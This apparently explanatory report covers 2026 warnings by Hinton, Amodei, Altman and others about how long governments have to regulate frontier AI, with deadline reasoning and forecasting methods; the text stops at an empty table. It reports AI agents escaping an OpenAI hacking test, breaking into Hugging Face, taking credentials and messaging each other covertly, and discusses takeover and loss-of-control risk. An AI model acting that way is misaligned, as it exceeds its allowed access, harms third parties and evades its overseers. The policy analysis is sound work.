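# How long governments have to act on advanced AI: the warnings and the reasoning behind them

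## The warnings, who issues them and what they ask for

During 2026, a number of AI researchers and heads of AI companies told governments that little time remained to regulate the most capable AI systems effectively. Geoffrey Hinton gave one of the shortest deadlines. Hinton, a British-Canadian computer scientist, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, the technique behind today's AI, and left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the technology's dangers. On 16 September 2026, he briefed members of the US Congress in Washington. Asked how long lawmakers had to act, he answered "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year", according to NDTV Profit, which relayed a report by NBC News. On 13 November, he spoke to the leaders of the 27 EU countries in Dublin, at their first meeting devoted to AI.

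Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, convened the Washington briefing and opened it to both parties. Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, names two other speakers, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra. Cotra had investigated the incident that formed the background to the meeting. In July, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a computer on their own) escaped from a test of their hacking skills at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Mint's *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton warns humans running out of time*, the agents reached dozens of servers, took data and credentials, and passed messages to one another through an improvised system. Hinton compared the breach to a "little Chernobyl".

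Because the briefing took place behind closed doors, the public knows it only through what the participants told reporters, and the accounts differ a little. NDTV Profit and Mint report that Hinton gave his answer to the lawmakers, while Fourlis (2026), in *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, reports that he gave it on his way out. The more important difference is in what the year measures. In NDTV Profit's version, it is the time left for Congress to set up safeguards. Hinton's remark about superintelligence is separate. He said that forecasts had once been thirty or fifty years and that many researchers now say "only a few years". Cumhuriyet's *Nobel ödüllü bilim insanı Geoffrey Hinton yapay zeka konusunda uyarıda bulundu* combines the two remarks, so that Hinton seems to expect superintelligence itself in about a year. NDTV Profit's version is more believable because it includes the question he was answering.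 Neither outlet reports how he got from a few years until superintelligence to one year for Congress.

### Frontier AI, superintelligence and recursive self-improvement

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. At present, these come from a small group of companies that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Because the category changes as the technology advances, a law about frontier AI needs a test for which models it covers. A common test is the amount of computing power used to train a model.

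Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual tasks. OpenAI's leaders still write of it as a future development. The warnings describe two ways people could lose control of it. Hinton worries that a system much cleverer than people may not share their goals. Alignment research tries to prevent this by getting AI systems to act in line with human intentions. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, warn that a system vastly beyond human understanding could escape human control even if its developers had aligned it perfectly.

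Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems design and build better AI systems with less and less human work. Each generation of models could shorten the wait for the next, so a government that had planned around the old pace could act too late.

The speakers disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun, mostly because they use the term differently. Hinton told reporters in September that AI "is designing better AI" already. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, reserves the phrase "full recursive self-improvement" for a model that builds its successor with no human involvement. He wrote on 30 November that today's AI cannot do that but may be able to in the near future, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). A partial version, which fits Hinton's statement, plainly exists. Anthropic's Claude models write more than 80%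 of the code that the company merges into its own systems. The research nonprofit METR, which examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff, estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers attributed much of that speedup to help from AI, as the Associated Press reported in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

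### Dublin, and a number that changed owners

António Costa presides over the European Council, where the EU's heads of state and government meet. He gave the opening session in Dublin to two outside guests, Hinton and Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French AI company Mistral. The pairing reflected the leaders' aim, which 24hod.sk's *EÚ nechce prehrať preteky v umelej inteligencii* (2026) describes as finding a way to catch up with the United States and China without putting citizens at risk. The article adds that Mistral rejects calls by some American executives to slow AI development.

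Two days before the meeting, Hinton said he had been telling people that AI might become smarter than them within ten years, and had thought he was the one scaring others. Then he heard lectures by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, whose message he summarised as "this stuff might happen in the next 18 months". Hinton found that terrifying and said he would pass it on to the government leaders on Friday. The English wording comes from Freedom Bunker's *That’s Terrifying* (2026), a repost, and Știrile ProTV's *„Nașul inteligenței artificiale” avertizează* reports the same remarks in Romanian.

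It is less certain whether Hinton did pass on the eighteen months. LBC's *AI should be for benefit rather than ‘ruination’ of mankind*, a Press Association report, covers what Micheál Martin, the Irish prime minister, and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told the press after the session. Martin said Hinton had strongly advocated global governance and regulation, and had made clear that he was a scientist and not a policy expert. Von der Leyen said Hinton had set out the "enormous risks" of "runaway AI" and had called on Europe to be the one to start a system of global governance. She also mentioned a comparison with the pharmaceutical sector, where companies test a product intensively before anyone can use it. Neither of them mentions a deadline in that report.

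Many readers will nevertheless have come away with a three-year figure and credited it to Hinton, though it came from Christiano, who told an audience in Toronto on 9 November that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within that time. Világgazdaság's *A mesterséges intelligencia „keresztapja” szerint az emberiség elpusztulhat* (2026), citing The Telegraph, attributes to Hinton the claim that within three years AI could reach a level at which humanity loses control. Știrile ProTV opens with the same attribution but later quotes Christiano making the claim. The headline of NTV's *Yapay zekanın babasından yeni uyarı* (2026) also attributes it to Hinton, although the article credits Christiano. Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center and helped to develop a training method behind today's chatbots. In September he also joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and its safety committee,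 which has the final say on whether OpenAI releases a new model.

Three figures circulated that week. Christiano spoke of a takeover within three years. Hinton took the eighteen-month figure from Christiano's lectures and tied it to AI becoming smarter than people, which could happen without a takeover. Hinton himself had been using ten years. In Washington, too, he had relied on what "a lot of the researchers" were saying. His two briefings are therefore weak independent evidence about timing. They presented other people's forecasts to lawmakers with a Nobel laureate's authority behind them, and treating Hinton and Christiano as two independent estimates would count the same estimate twice.

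Costa announced that the leaders would discuss AI again on 5 February 2027 in Alden Biesen, Belgium, twelve weeks after Hinton spoke to them.

### The company heads

*Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei's essay of June 2026, gives the fullest argument about timing of any of these warnings. He starts from scaling laws, the observed pattern that a model's general ability rises with the computing power its developers put in. If they hold for only "a year or two longer", he writes, the likely result is what he calls powerful AI, or "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". To illustrate, he imagines a virtual population of 100 million, with ten million working on weapons research and another ten million on military strategy. Counted from June 2026, his timeline points to between mid-2027 and mid-2028. That estimate depends on the scaling laws holding, and even if they do, Amodei claims only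 that powerful AI is likely.

He then contrasts this with the speed of politics. Congress can take several years to act, and in that time AI can go from an amusing toy to the full country of geniuses. Policymakers had begun to act by June, but he worried that their early actions were "at least a year out of step" with the technology. He gives no calculation for that year, which seems to be an insider's impression of how far the rules under discussion lagged behind the models his company was building. It is a delay that has already happened, unlike Hinton's year, which is still to come.

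In the last part of the essay, headed "A window of opportunity", Amodei says policymakers have become unusually willing to act because of visible risks, AI's first economic effects and a public backlash against unregulated AI. This window has little to do with a technical deadline, since policymakers could lose that willingness before any dangerous system arrives or keep it after one does. He gives no date for the window.

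What he asks for follows from a change of mind about evidence. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, nobody could say what form the risks would take, and a detailed law might have imposed pointless duties while missing the real danger. Anthropic therefore supported laws that make developers disclose their safety procedures and test results, though it had also given governments an eighteen-month deadline for targeted rules in 2024. What persuaded him that the time for disclosure alone had passed was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that showed how serious a risk frontier AI poses to computer security. He now wants something like the Federal Aviation Administration, the US agency that certifies aircraft:

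- Models above a threshold of computing power would undergo mandatory testing by a qualified third party, either a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects.
- The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three.
- The government could block or deter the deployment of a model whose risks it finds unacceptable in any of these areas, with protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.
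- Developers would have to secure their models against theft and promptly report safety incidents.

By the end of November, Amodei (2026) had expanded his proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* to a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators who work inside the companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and "pacing the frontier of AI", a theme he introduced in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The June proposal centres on the deployment of a finished model. Under the November principles, as Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes them, regulators could also block training and a company's internal use of a model. The change makes sense given his fear of recursive self-improvement. A model that builds its own successor would do so inside the company, perhaps months before any release,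 so a test at release would come too late to prevent it.

Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* on the same day, within hours of Amodei's essay according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). They propose limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, which could loosen as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. They also want developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The first threshold would depend on whether a developer can reliably monitor what its model is doing. To locate the thresholds, they suggest using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity is an unreliable basis for a shared rule. OpenAI's own chief scientist,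 Jakub Pachocki, concedes that its values are hard to compare between laboratories and that it misses gains from step-by-step reasoning.

Altman and Brockman address other developers more than legislators. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that they call on rival companies to join them in committing never to build superintelligence if doing so would mean giving up human control. They argue that common standards would let a cautious company avoid falling behind its competitors. InfoCom points out that they do not say how the limits would be enforced or what role governments might play. OpenAI had been more specific about governments on 21 September, when its *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for international standards led by the United States.

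| Speaker | Date in 2026 | Audience | Time stated | Event feared | Action asked for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | 16 September | Members of Congress and reporters, Washington | "Maybe a year" for lawmakers to act | AI that improves itself gets out of control | Safeguards; a slower pace of development |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 13 November | EU leaders, Dublin | Eighteen months, relayed from Christiano, in remarks two days earlier; no deadline in the leaders' accounts | AI smarter than people; "runaway AI" | Global regulation, with Europe starting it |
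| Dario Amodei | June | Policymakers and the public, mainly in the US | "A year or two" more of scaling; policy already a year behind | Powerful AI arrives before the rules for it | Mandatory outside testing; power to block deployment |
| Dario Amodei | 30 November | Congress and the public | "Near future" | Full recursive self-improvement | A federal law with testing, embedded evaluators and limits on speed |
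| Sam Altman and Greg Brockman | 30 November | Other AI developers and the public | "Soon" | Superintelligence beyond human understanding and control | Shared standards; proof of safeguards at each capability threshold |

### Dated and undated warnings

The dated warnings fall close together. Hinton's year runs out around September 2027, Amodei's condition could be met between mid-2027 and mid-2028, and Christiano's eighteen months, as Hinton relayed them, end in May 2028. The closeness is partly an accident of wording, because the dates refer to different things. Hinton's year is the time left for making rules. Amodei estimates when a capability would arrive if a trend continues. Christiano's eighteen months refer to something that "might" happen, which a person can believe without thinking it likely. If powerful AI were to arrive in mid-2028 and a law took two years to bind anyone, Congress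 would have had to start in mid-2026. Amodei's forecast would then be more urgent than Hinton's deadline, although it names a later date.

Altman's "soon" comes from a post that accompanied the November proposal. He wrote that progress will depend in the immediate term on alignment and on whether developers can monitor their models, "but soon society will have to decide" how much smarter than people it is comfortable with AI becoming. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes the post at length, and it contains no year. Altman comes closest to giving one in Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, where he says it would be "very bad" if the world and the AI companies treated the next four years as they had treated the last four. That gives a period in which to behave differently, but no deadline for having anything in place. Such a warning is hard to prove wrong,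 which protects the speaker, but it doesn't help a legislature decide whether a bill can wait for the next session.

### Testing, slowing and stopping

Most of these speakers, including Hinton despite his alarm, want AI development to continue under conditions. Besides global regulation, Hinton wants developers to show an independent body that a model is safe before they release it, which NTV notes he has compared to the approval of medicines. He goes further when he says "We need to slow down", but the September reports don't specify by how much or who would do the slowing. According to a machine-written summary at the top of Fourlis's article, which carries a warning that it may contain errors, Hinton proposed a law requiring shutdown mechanisms in advanced models, and Senator Rand Paul objected out of concern for innovation. Two members of the House, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel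 Moran, have put forward a similar bill, the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers to keep the technical means to slow, pause or shut down a dangerous system, but would not require them to use it.

On 3 September, thirteen days before the briefing he convened, Sanders announced legislation to permanently ban superintelligence and renewed his demand for a pause in advanced AI development. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. According to Mint, the pause would last until safety rules are in place, so a slow legislature would prolong it. Under a testing law, companies would keep building while Congress, the agency and the testers get ready, so the deadlines matter most for those who ask for tests.

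In his November essay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that the benefits are large, and he believes that companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that they could not. In June he had written that the most powerful systems might come to resemble weaponizable nuclear material more than aircraft, "perhaps relatively soon", and that governments might then need harsher measures than testing. He declined to propose any at the time because he thought policy should address the dangers already emerging while preparing for a faster response to later ones.

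## What it means to say that a window closes

In warnings about AI, the window is the period in which government action can still achieve a stated aim at acceptable cost. It ends with a closing event, the development after which the same action would fail or cost far more. The lead time is the time from deciding to act until a rule actually binds developers. Subtracting it gives the latest start date:

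latest start date = date of the closing event − lead time

If the closing event falls on 1 January 2030 and the lead time is thirty months, the government has to start by 1 July 2027. A government that starts in 2028 may still pass a good law, but developers will not have to obey it until after the event that lawmakers wanted to prevent.

The definition includes a stated aim because a government can act in time for one aim but too late for another. The ban on superintelligence that Sanders wants has to be in force before anyone builds it. The AI Kill Switch Act could still do some good after several dangerous models had appeared, if people could shut down the next one.

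The lead time ends when developers have to comply, which may be long after a president signs the law. Its start is harder to identify. The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act* reported that in mid-September 2026 senators from both parties were working on a bill that would require companies to test for catastrophic dangers and report them, but nobody had published a text. Individual senators had decided to act by then, but it is hard to say that Congress had. The US government had also introduced a voluntary security review of advanced models in early August. The review may reduce the danger in the meantime, but it doesn't end the lead time, because developers don't have to take part.

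### The three premises behind a deadline

Anyone who tells a government that it has a year left relies on three premises, whether or not they state them:

1. A particular event will happen, or may well happen, by a certain date.
2. Government action after that event would work much less well than action before it.
3. The government needs a certain amount of time to get from a decision to a binding rule.

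A deadline depends on all of these premises. A government could respond after the event if rules worked just as well then, or wait until the day before if it could bind developers overnight. Judging the premises also takes different kinds of knowledge. An AI researcher has some authority on when a capability will arrive, but less on how long a legislature takes to act.

Hinton's "maybe a year" is a good estimate to put in this form because he gave reasons for it. In NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026), his reasons are that forecasts for superintelligence have shortened and that AI already designs better AI, both of which concern the first premise. He expects AI to "get out of control unless we do something", so the closing event is a loss of control. According to Cumhuriyet's report of his warning, perhaps only a year remains to put safeguards in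 place before people lose control completely.

He did not explain in September why later action would fail. He came closer to an explanation around the time of the Dublin meeting, when he said that a superintelligent AI controls people and not the reverse, according to Știrile ProTV. If that is right, a regulator could not enforce a rule against such a system. But this is an assertion about superintelligence, and it leaves open whether governments could act usefully against the weaker systems that come first.

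The reports of both occasions omit the third premise, the lead time, so Hinton's "maybe a year" could mean two different things. He may have meant that safeguards have to be working within a year. Loss of control would then be only about a year away, sooner than the "few years" he gave for superintelligence, and a Congress that needs two years to bind developers would already have been a year late when he spoke. Or he may have meant that Congress has to start within a year. If superintelligence is three years away, that implies a lead time of two years. The second reading fits his own numbers better, but the news reports favour the first, since they describe a year to establish safeguards.

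### Four things people call a window

Politicians, journalists and researchers use "window" for at least four different periods:

| Period | What ends it | Can it reopen? |
|---|---|---|
| Time before a dangerous capability exists | A developer builds a system that has it | Hardly, since the knowledge remains |
| Time before people lose control over that capability | They can no longer correct or stop the system | Not if the loss is permanent |
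| Political attention | Other news, or fading public concern | Yes, for example after a new incident |
| Free days in the legislative calendar | A recess or the end of a session | Yes, usually on a date known in advance |

Events in 2026 show that these two periods can end at different times. The period before AI agents could break into other companies' computers without being told to ended in July at the latest, when agents attacked Hugging Face. The period before people lose control did not end then, since investigators could afterwards reconstruct what the agents had done. According to Știrile ProTV, Christiano sees a reasonable probability that a similar failure could lead to an irreversible takeover.

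Political attention was high in September. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, quit on 8 September and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Within days, dozens of lawmakers were promoting proposals, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*. Representative Ro Khanna called for a new federal agency, and Representative Anna Paulina Luna called for a special session of Congress. Senator Amy Klobuchar, who was drafting a bill on nuclear and biological threats that AI makes possible, said it was clear that "we need to act now and not wait".

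At the same time, the House had four legislative days left before its members went home to campaign for the elections on 3 November, The Straits Times reports, and no bill was close to passing. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, call the window "essentially shut" until after the elections. Senator John Kennedy told them that passing an AI bill would certainly be impossible before the elections and probably also in the lame-duck session, the weeks between an election and the start of the new Congress in January. He planned to seek unanimous consent for his own bill, which would require a kill switch that companies control. Unanimous consent lets the Senate pass a bill quickly, but any senator can block it by objecting.

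For years, Congress had plenty of days in session, and the dangers now under discussion were further off, but few members felt any urgency. Their working groups and committees produced road maps and basic proposals, according to Hindustan Times, but no law on AI models. After a catastrophe, lawmakers might have both the will and the time to act, but people might already have lost control of AI, and then no law could help. The only combination ruled out is that people lose control over a capability before it exists.

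In the formula, capabilities and control determine the date of the closing event, while attention and session days affect the lead time. If Congress cannot take up a bill in September and has to wait until January, the lead time grows by more than three months while AI development continues as before. The fact that a new Congress will meet in January therefore does not answer Hinton's warning, which was about control and not the legislative calendar.

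### Cliffs and slopes

A window can close suddenly, so that action after a certain date is pointless, or gradually, so that each month of delay makes the aim harder or more expensive to reach but no month is the last in which action is useful. People who name a date usually give the impression that the window will close suddenly.

Climate policy went through this confusion with its "12-year deadline". In 2018 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations group of climate scientists, reported that to limit warming to 1.5°C, governments would have to cut emissions by about half by 2030 and reach net zero around the middle of the century. Headline writers dropped the approximations and announced that twelve years remained to prevent a catastrophe. Wagner and Samaras, in *Do We Really Have Only 12 Years to Avoid Climate Disaster?*, call that deadline both wrong and right.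 It is wrong because the world does not end in 2030 if emissions stay high. They quote the climate scientist Kate Marvel: "Climate change isn’t a cliff we fall off, but a slope we slide down." They argue that it will therefore never be too late to reduce emissions.

They call the deadline right because cutting emissions has a long lead time. When they wrote in 2019, cars on American roads were about twelve years old on average, a car sold in 2020 could still be running in 2040, and some coal plants from the 1950s were still producing electricity. A government that wants much lower emissions in a decade therefore has to change what people buy and build now. The deadline follows from a target that people chose and from how slowly infrastructure is replaced, so it can be right even if no catastrophe happens on the target date.

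An article published by APS, the American Physical Society, compares climate change to a dangerous highway on which the driver should take the earliest possible exit. A driver who misses one exit should take the next. This is good advice when harm grows gradually but useless after a point of no return, and a gradually worsening problem can include such points. The climate scientist Daniel Swain, in UCLA's *Daniel Swain in InsideClimate News*, rejects the idea that a single threshold decides whether the climate remains habitable. He adds that twelve years may even be too lenient, because key parts of the climate system may already have reached or passed tipping points.

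AI policy involves both cliffs and slopes. A permanent loss of control would be a cliff, because no later law could repair it. Computer security looks more like a slope. Each month that companies develop hacking agents without mandatory tests may lead to more break-ins, but a testing rule that binds in 2028 would still help against attacks in 2029. Missing a deadline is therefore a reason to give up on a rule only if the deadline was a cliff.

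When the cost of acting rises gradually, the closing date also depends on how much cost a person will accept. Suppose that each month of delay adds 5% of the original cost to an effective rule. Someone willing to pay up to double would say the window closes after 20 months, and someone willing to pay triple would say 40, even if they agreed on every fact. Some of the disagreement among people who warn about AI may come from differences in how much cost they would accept, and better forecasts would not settle it.

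### When nobody knows the date

No real closing event has a known date, although this section has assumed one so far. A forecaster can at most say how likely the event is to have happened by a given month. The chance that a government's rule comes too late is therefore the chance that the event happens before the rule becomes binding.

Let F(t) be the chance that the closing event has happened by month t, and let L be the lead time in months. A government that starts now is late with probability F(L), and one that waits w months before starting is late with probability F(w + L). If the lead time is uncertain, the government has to average these probabilities over the possible values of L.

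Suppose, as an invented example, that the chance of closure is 10% by month 12, 25% by month 24 and 50% by month 48, and that it rises evenly between those points. A government with a lead time of 12 months has a 10% chance of being late. For a government with a lead time of 30 months, which is a quarter of the way from month 24 to month 48, the chance is 25% plus a quarter of the 25-point rise, or about 31%. The faster government could wait a year and still run less risk than the slower one that starts today, because its rule would bind at month 24, when the chance is 25%. If the slower government also waited a year, its chance of being late would rise to about 44%.

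The latest start date now depends on how much risk a government accepts:

| Accepted chance of being late | Month when closure becomes that likely | Latest start with a 30-month lead time | Latest start with a 12-month lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12 | 18 months ago | Now |
| 25% | 24 | 6 months ago | In 12 months |
| 50% | 48 | In 18 months | In 36 months |

The bottom row shows the risk of planning around a single best guess. The window is as likely as not to have closed by month 48, the median. If the slower government puts that month into the simple formula, it gets 18 months to spare. If it uses them all, its rule has only an even chance of being in place in time.

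This is why "it will probably take longer" does not refute a deadline. In the example, there is about a 69% chance that the window will stay open longer than the 30 months the slower government needs. That government should still have started half a year ago if it wants to keep its risk of being late below a quarter. To refute the deadline, a critic would have to show that the window is very unlikely to close within the lead time, that the government could act faster, or that later action would work about as well. A critic could also accept the odds and argue that a law made too early would do more harm than the delay it avoids.

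Cryptographers have reasoned this way about quantum computers for more than a decade. Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, argues that large quantum computers will break the public-key encryption now in use, so organisations have to replace it before anyone builds one. The International Risk Podcast's *Not If, But When* sets out his method, which uses three lengths of time: how long information has to stay secret (X), how long the replacement takes (Y), and how long until the quantum computer arrives (Z). If X plus Y is greater than Z, the organisation is already late. For example, if files have to stay secret for ten years, the replacement takes five and the computer arrives in twelve, the organisation is three years behind. The secrecy period counts because an attacker can copy encrypted files today and read them later. In the AI formula, Y becomes the lead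 time and Z the time until the closing event.

The podcast's article gives Mosca's odds as 10% within five years and around 30% within ten, so by his estimate the machine will probably take more than a decade. The article still concludes that the world must prepare as if its arrival were inevitable. That conclusion is too strong, because a 30% chance justifies preparation only if the loss prevented is much greater than the effort of preparing. This may well be true for encryption, since Mosca could already point to workable replacements in 2015. Legislators have less basis for judging whether it is true for frontier AI, because experts do not agree on which rule would keep a superintelligence under control.

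They also have poorer estimates of the odds to work with. Hinton calls the risk of losing control significant and says experts are guessing at its size, according to Wood (2026), in *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence*. Freedom Bunker cites his own estimate, without a date, of a 10% to 20% chance that AI escapes human control and wipes out humanity. The formula needs a date, because 15% over two years and 15% over fifty years give very different chances of being late. Christiano's warning of a "meaningful risk" within six to twelve months and a "high risk" within three years is closer to what a government needs. It gives two points on the curve F, though without numbers. If "meaningful" stood for 5%, even a government that could bind developers within a year might be too late one time in twenty.

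### Warnings that leave out the event or the date

On 14 October 2026, Kamala Harris, the former US vice president, spoke at the Asan Institute for Policy Studies in South Korea. The News International's *‘Window is shutting’* (2026) reports that she urged governments and companies to act promptly against three existential dangers: cybersecurity threats, uncontrolled autonomous weapons and uncontrolled autonomous agents. The article doesn't give a date when the window will close or an event that would close it, but the reporter may have left these out.

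Harris's warning seems to cover several windows that would close in different ways. For autonomous agents, the window could close with a permanent loss of control. For cybersecurity, the capability already exists, and the remaining chance to act seems to be shrinking gradually. For weapons, the window might close once many armies rely on them and refuse to give them up. The time needed to act would also differ. A national law can bind AI companies, while limits on weapons would probably need the agreement of rival states, and she has asked the United States to cooperate with China on shared risks. As with Altman's "soon", a legislator who agrees with her still cannot work out how long a bill can wait.

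Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, also gives no date in his title, but his closing event is easier to identify. A ban on superintelligence has to be in force before someone builds a system that people cannot stop. Miotti urges governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". Under the formula, waiting leaves enough time only if the warning comes at least one full lead time before the closing event. For a government that needs 30 months, an incident one year before the loss of control would come 18 months too late.

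## How forecasts of AI progress become dates for governments

Setting a deadline for government action requires a date, or at least odds, for the event after which governments could no longer act. The people who warned governments in 2026 drew on three kinds of forecast: measured trends extended into the future, panels and models built for forecasting, and the judgement of people who know the AI companies from inside. The forecast dates range from early 2027 to the middle of the century. Much of that spread arises because the forecasters are predicting different events, few of which would end a government's ability to act.

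### Extending a trend

Most arguments from trends use METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR collects tasks, most of them in software, and records how long skilled people take to do them. It then tests each model on the same tasks. Models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, and METR works out the task length at which the success rate falls to 50%. A model with a 12-hour horizon can therefore do about half of the tasks that would take a skilled person 12 hours, though the model may need far less time.

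Measuring tasks by how long they take people puts easy and hard tests on one scale. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that models used to master each new test so quickly that nobody could draw a long trend line through the scores. METR combined three sets of tasks, including one of 66 small steps in software work that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds and one of research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours.

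The newsletter Understanding AI lists some of the results. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, had a horizon of about 30 seconds. GPT-4 reached 4 minutes in March 2023, GPT-5 reached 3 hours in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a horizon of at least 16 hours.

The horizon has grown roughly exponentially, so people summarise the trend by its doubling time. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) put this at around seven months. Newer estimates differ mainly in which years they cover. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 89 days for models since 2024 and about 196 days, or six and a half months, for the whole series since 2019. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, calculated 4.2 months from METR's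 results at an 80% success rate, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) also gives roughly four months.

To get a date, a forecaster picks a target and counts the doublings:

months needed = doubling time × log₂(target horizon ÷ current horizon)

A common target is a working month, about 167 hours. That is a little more than ten times 16 hours, or 3.4 doublings. The count starts in March 2026, when METR evaluated Mythos Preview.

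| Doubling time | Months from 16 to 167 hours | Date reached |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 10 | January 2027 |
| 4 months | 13.5 | Around May 2027 |
| 6.5 months | 22 | January 2028 |

The choice of doubling time moves the date by a year, but the starting point matters much less. If the true horizon in March was 12 hours rather than 16, the four-month trend would reach a working month less than two months later. In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, Fox therefore rightly tells policymakers to watch the slope of the curve more than the current point on it. The slope is also hard to estimate. In 2025, METR was fairly confident only that the horizon doubled between one and four times a year. At those rates, going from 16 hours to a working month would take 10 to 41 months.

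METR warns that time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks. When a model can do most of the tasks in a test, the test can no longer measure how much more the model can do. The calculation therefore starts at the limit of what METR can measure and extrapolates to ten times that length. If a model reached a horizon of 167 hours next spring, METR would need a new set of much longer tasks to confirm it, and skilled people would first have to spend weeks doing those tasks to establish how long they take.

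The date also depends on the success rate required. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, that model's horizon was 4 hours and 49 minutes at a 50% success rate but 27 minutes at 80%, a gap of about 3.4 doublings. If the gap stays that wide and horizons keep doubling every four months, models will complete month-long tasks 50% of the time by May 2027, but 80% of the time only in mid-2028. Which date matters depends on the danger. An attacker who can try a hundred times doesn't need a model that usually succeeds, but a company that wants to hand over its research to AI probably does.

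The tasks are also tidier than most work. METR can check the answers automatically, but an answer that passes may still be poor. METR's *Notes*, a collection of its less formal research, includes a study of software changes that AI agents had written and that passed the tests in a popular benchmark. The people who maintain the software would have rejected roughly half of them. A one-month horizon on METR's tasks would therefore not mean that a company could give a model a month of an employee's work and use the result.

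The same calculation recently gave a later date. In July 2025, Infobae's *La revolución de los modelos de lenguaje pone a prueba los límites* reported that models could do a month's work by 2030 if the seven-month trend held. Megan Kinniment, a METR researcher, warned at the time that a shortage of data or other bottlenecks could slow progress. So far, progress has instead been faster than that trend, and the newer doubling times have moved the date two or three years earlier in less than two years.

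Whether the faster pace will last depends on what caused it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, fitted several kinds of curve to past results and tested how well each predicted results left out of the fit. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributes it to reasoning models. Developers train these models to work through a problem step by step, largely by rewarding them for correct answers. Part of the gain may have come from putting a growing share of computing power into this kind of training, and that share cannot grow forever. The four-month trend will slow down if this was the main cause, but it could get even faster if the main cause is that AI now helps to build AI.

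### Forecasters and their definitions

Forecasters can extend a trend to estimate when AI will reach a particular test score, but many policymakers would rather know when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. AGI roughly means an AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work people do, but forecasters define it in very different ways.

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published the best-known scenario, *AI 2027*, in April 2025. It describes events month by month, with AGI in 2027 and possibly superintelligence in 2028. Scott Alexander, a co-author, told Patel that the aim was to make such a sequence concrete and to try to get it right. He added that "the median outcome for a forecast like this is being totally humiliated".

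A scenario describes one path, and its authors need not think that path more likely than not. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives a 25% chance of it by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. The scenario that made him famous among policymakers therefore falls in the earliest quarter of his forecast. He takes early dates seriously because the time-horizon trend reaches human level around then. AI that improves itself could bring the date forward, though he says he doesn't know how fast that would go. A shortage of computing power from about 2028 could push it back.

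The group also builds mathematical models of how AI speeds up AI research. In its April 2026 update, it put the horizon's doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, made a simpler version of the group's model with only eight parameters. According to METR, this version predicts that AI will do 99% of AI research and development work in around 2032.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, gets a much later date. In April and May 2026, it surveyed a panel of experts, along with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives a median date for AGI of 2050 among the experts and 2047 among the superforecasters. These dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and the panel's median estimate of the chance of that is 80%. Someone who held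 both median views would therefore put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40% rather than 50%. The survey also uses a demanding definition of AGI, an AI that is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every occupation that is mainly non-physical.

Users of Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, predict dates for two versions of the event. In late July 2026, they expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028 and the "first general AI system" in October 2032.

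| Forecast | What has to happen | Central date |
|---|---|---|
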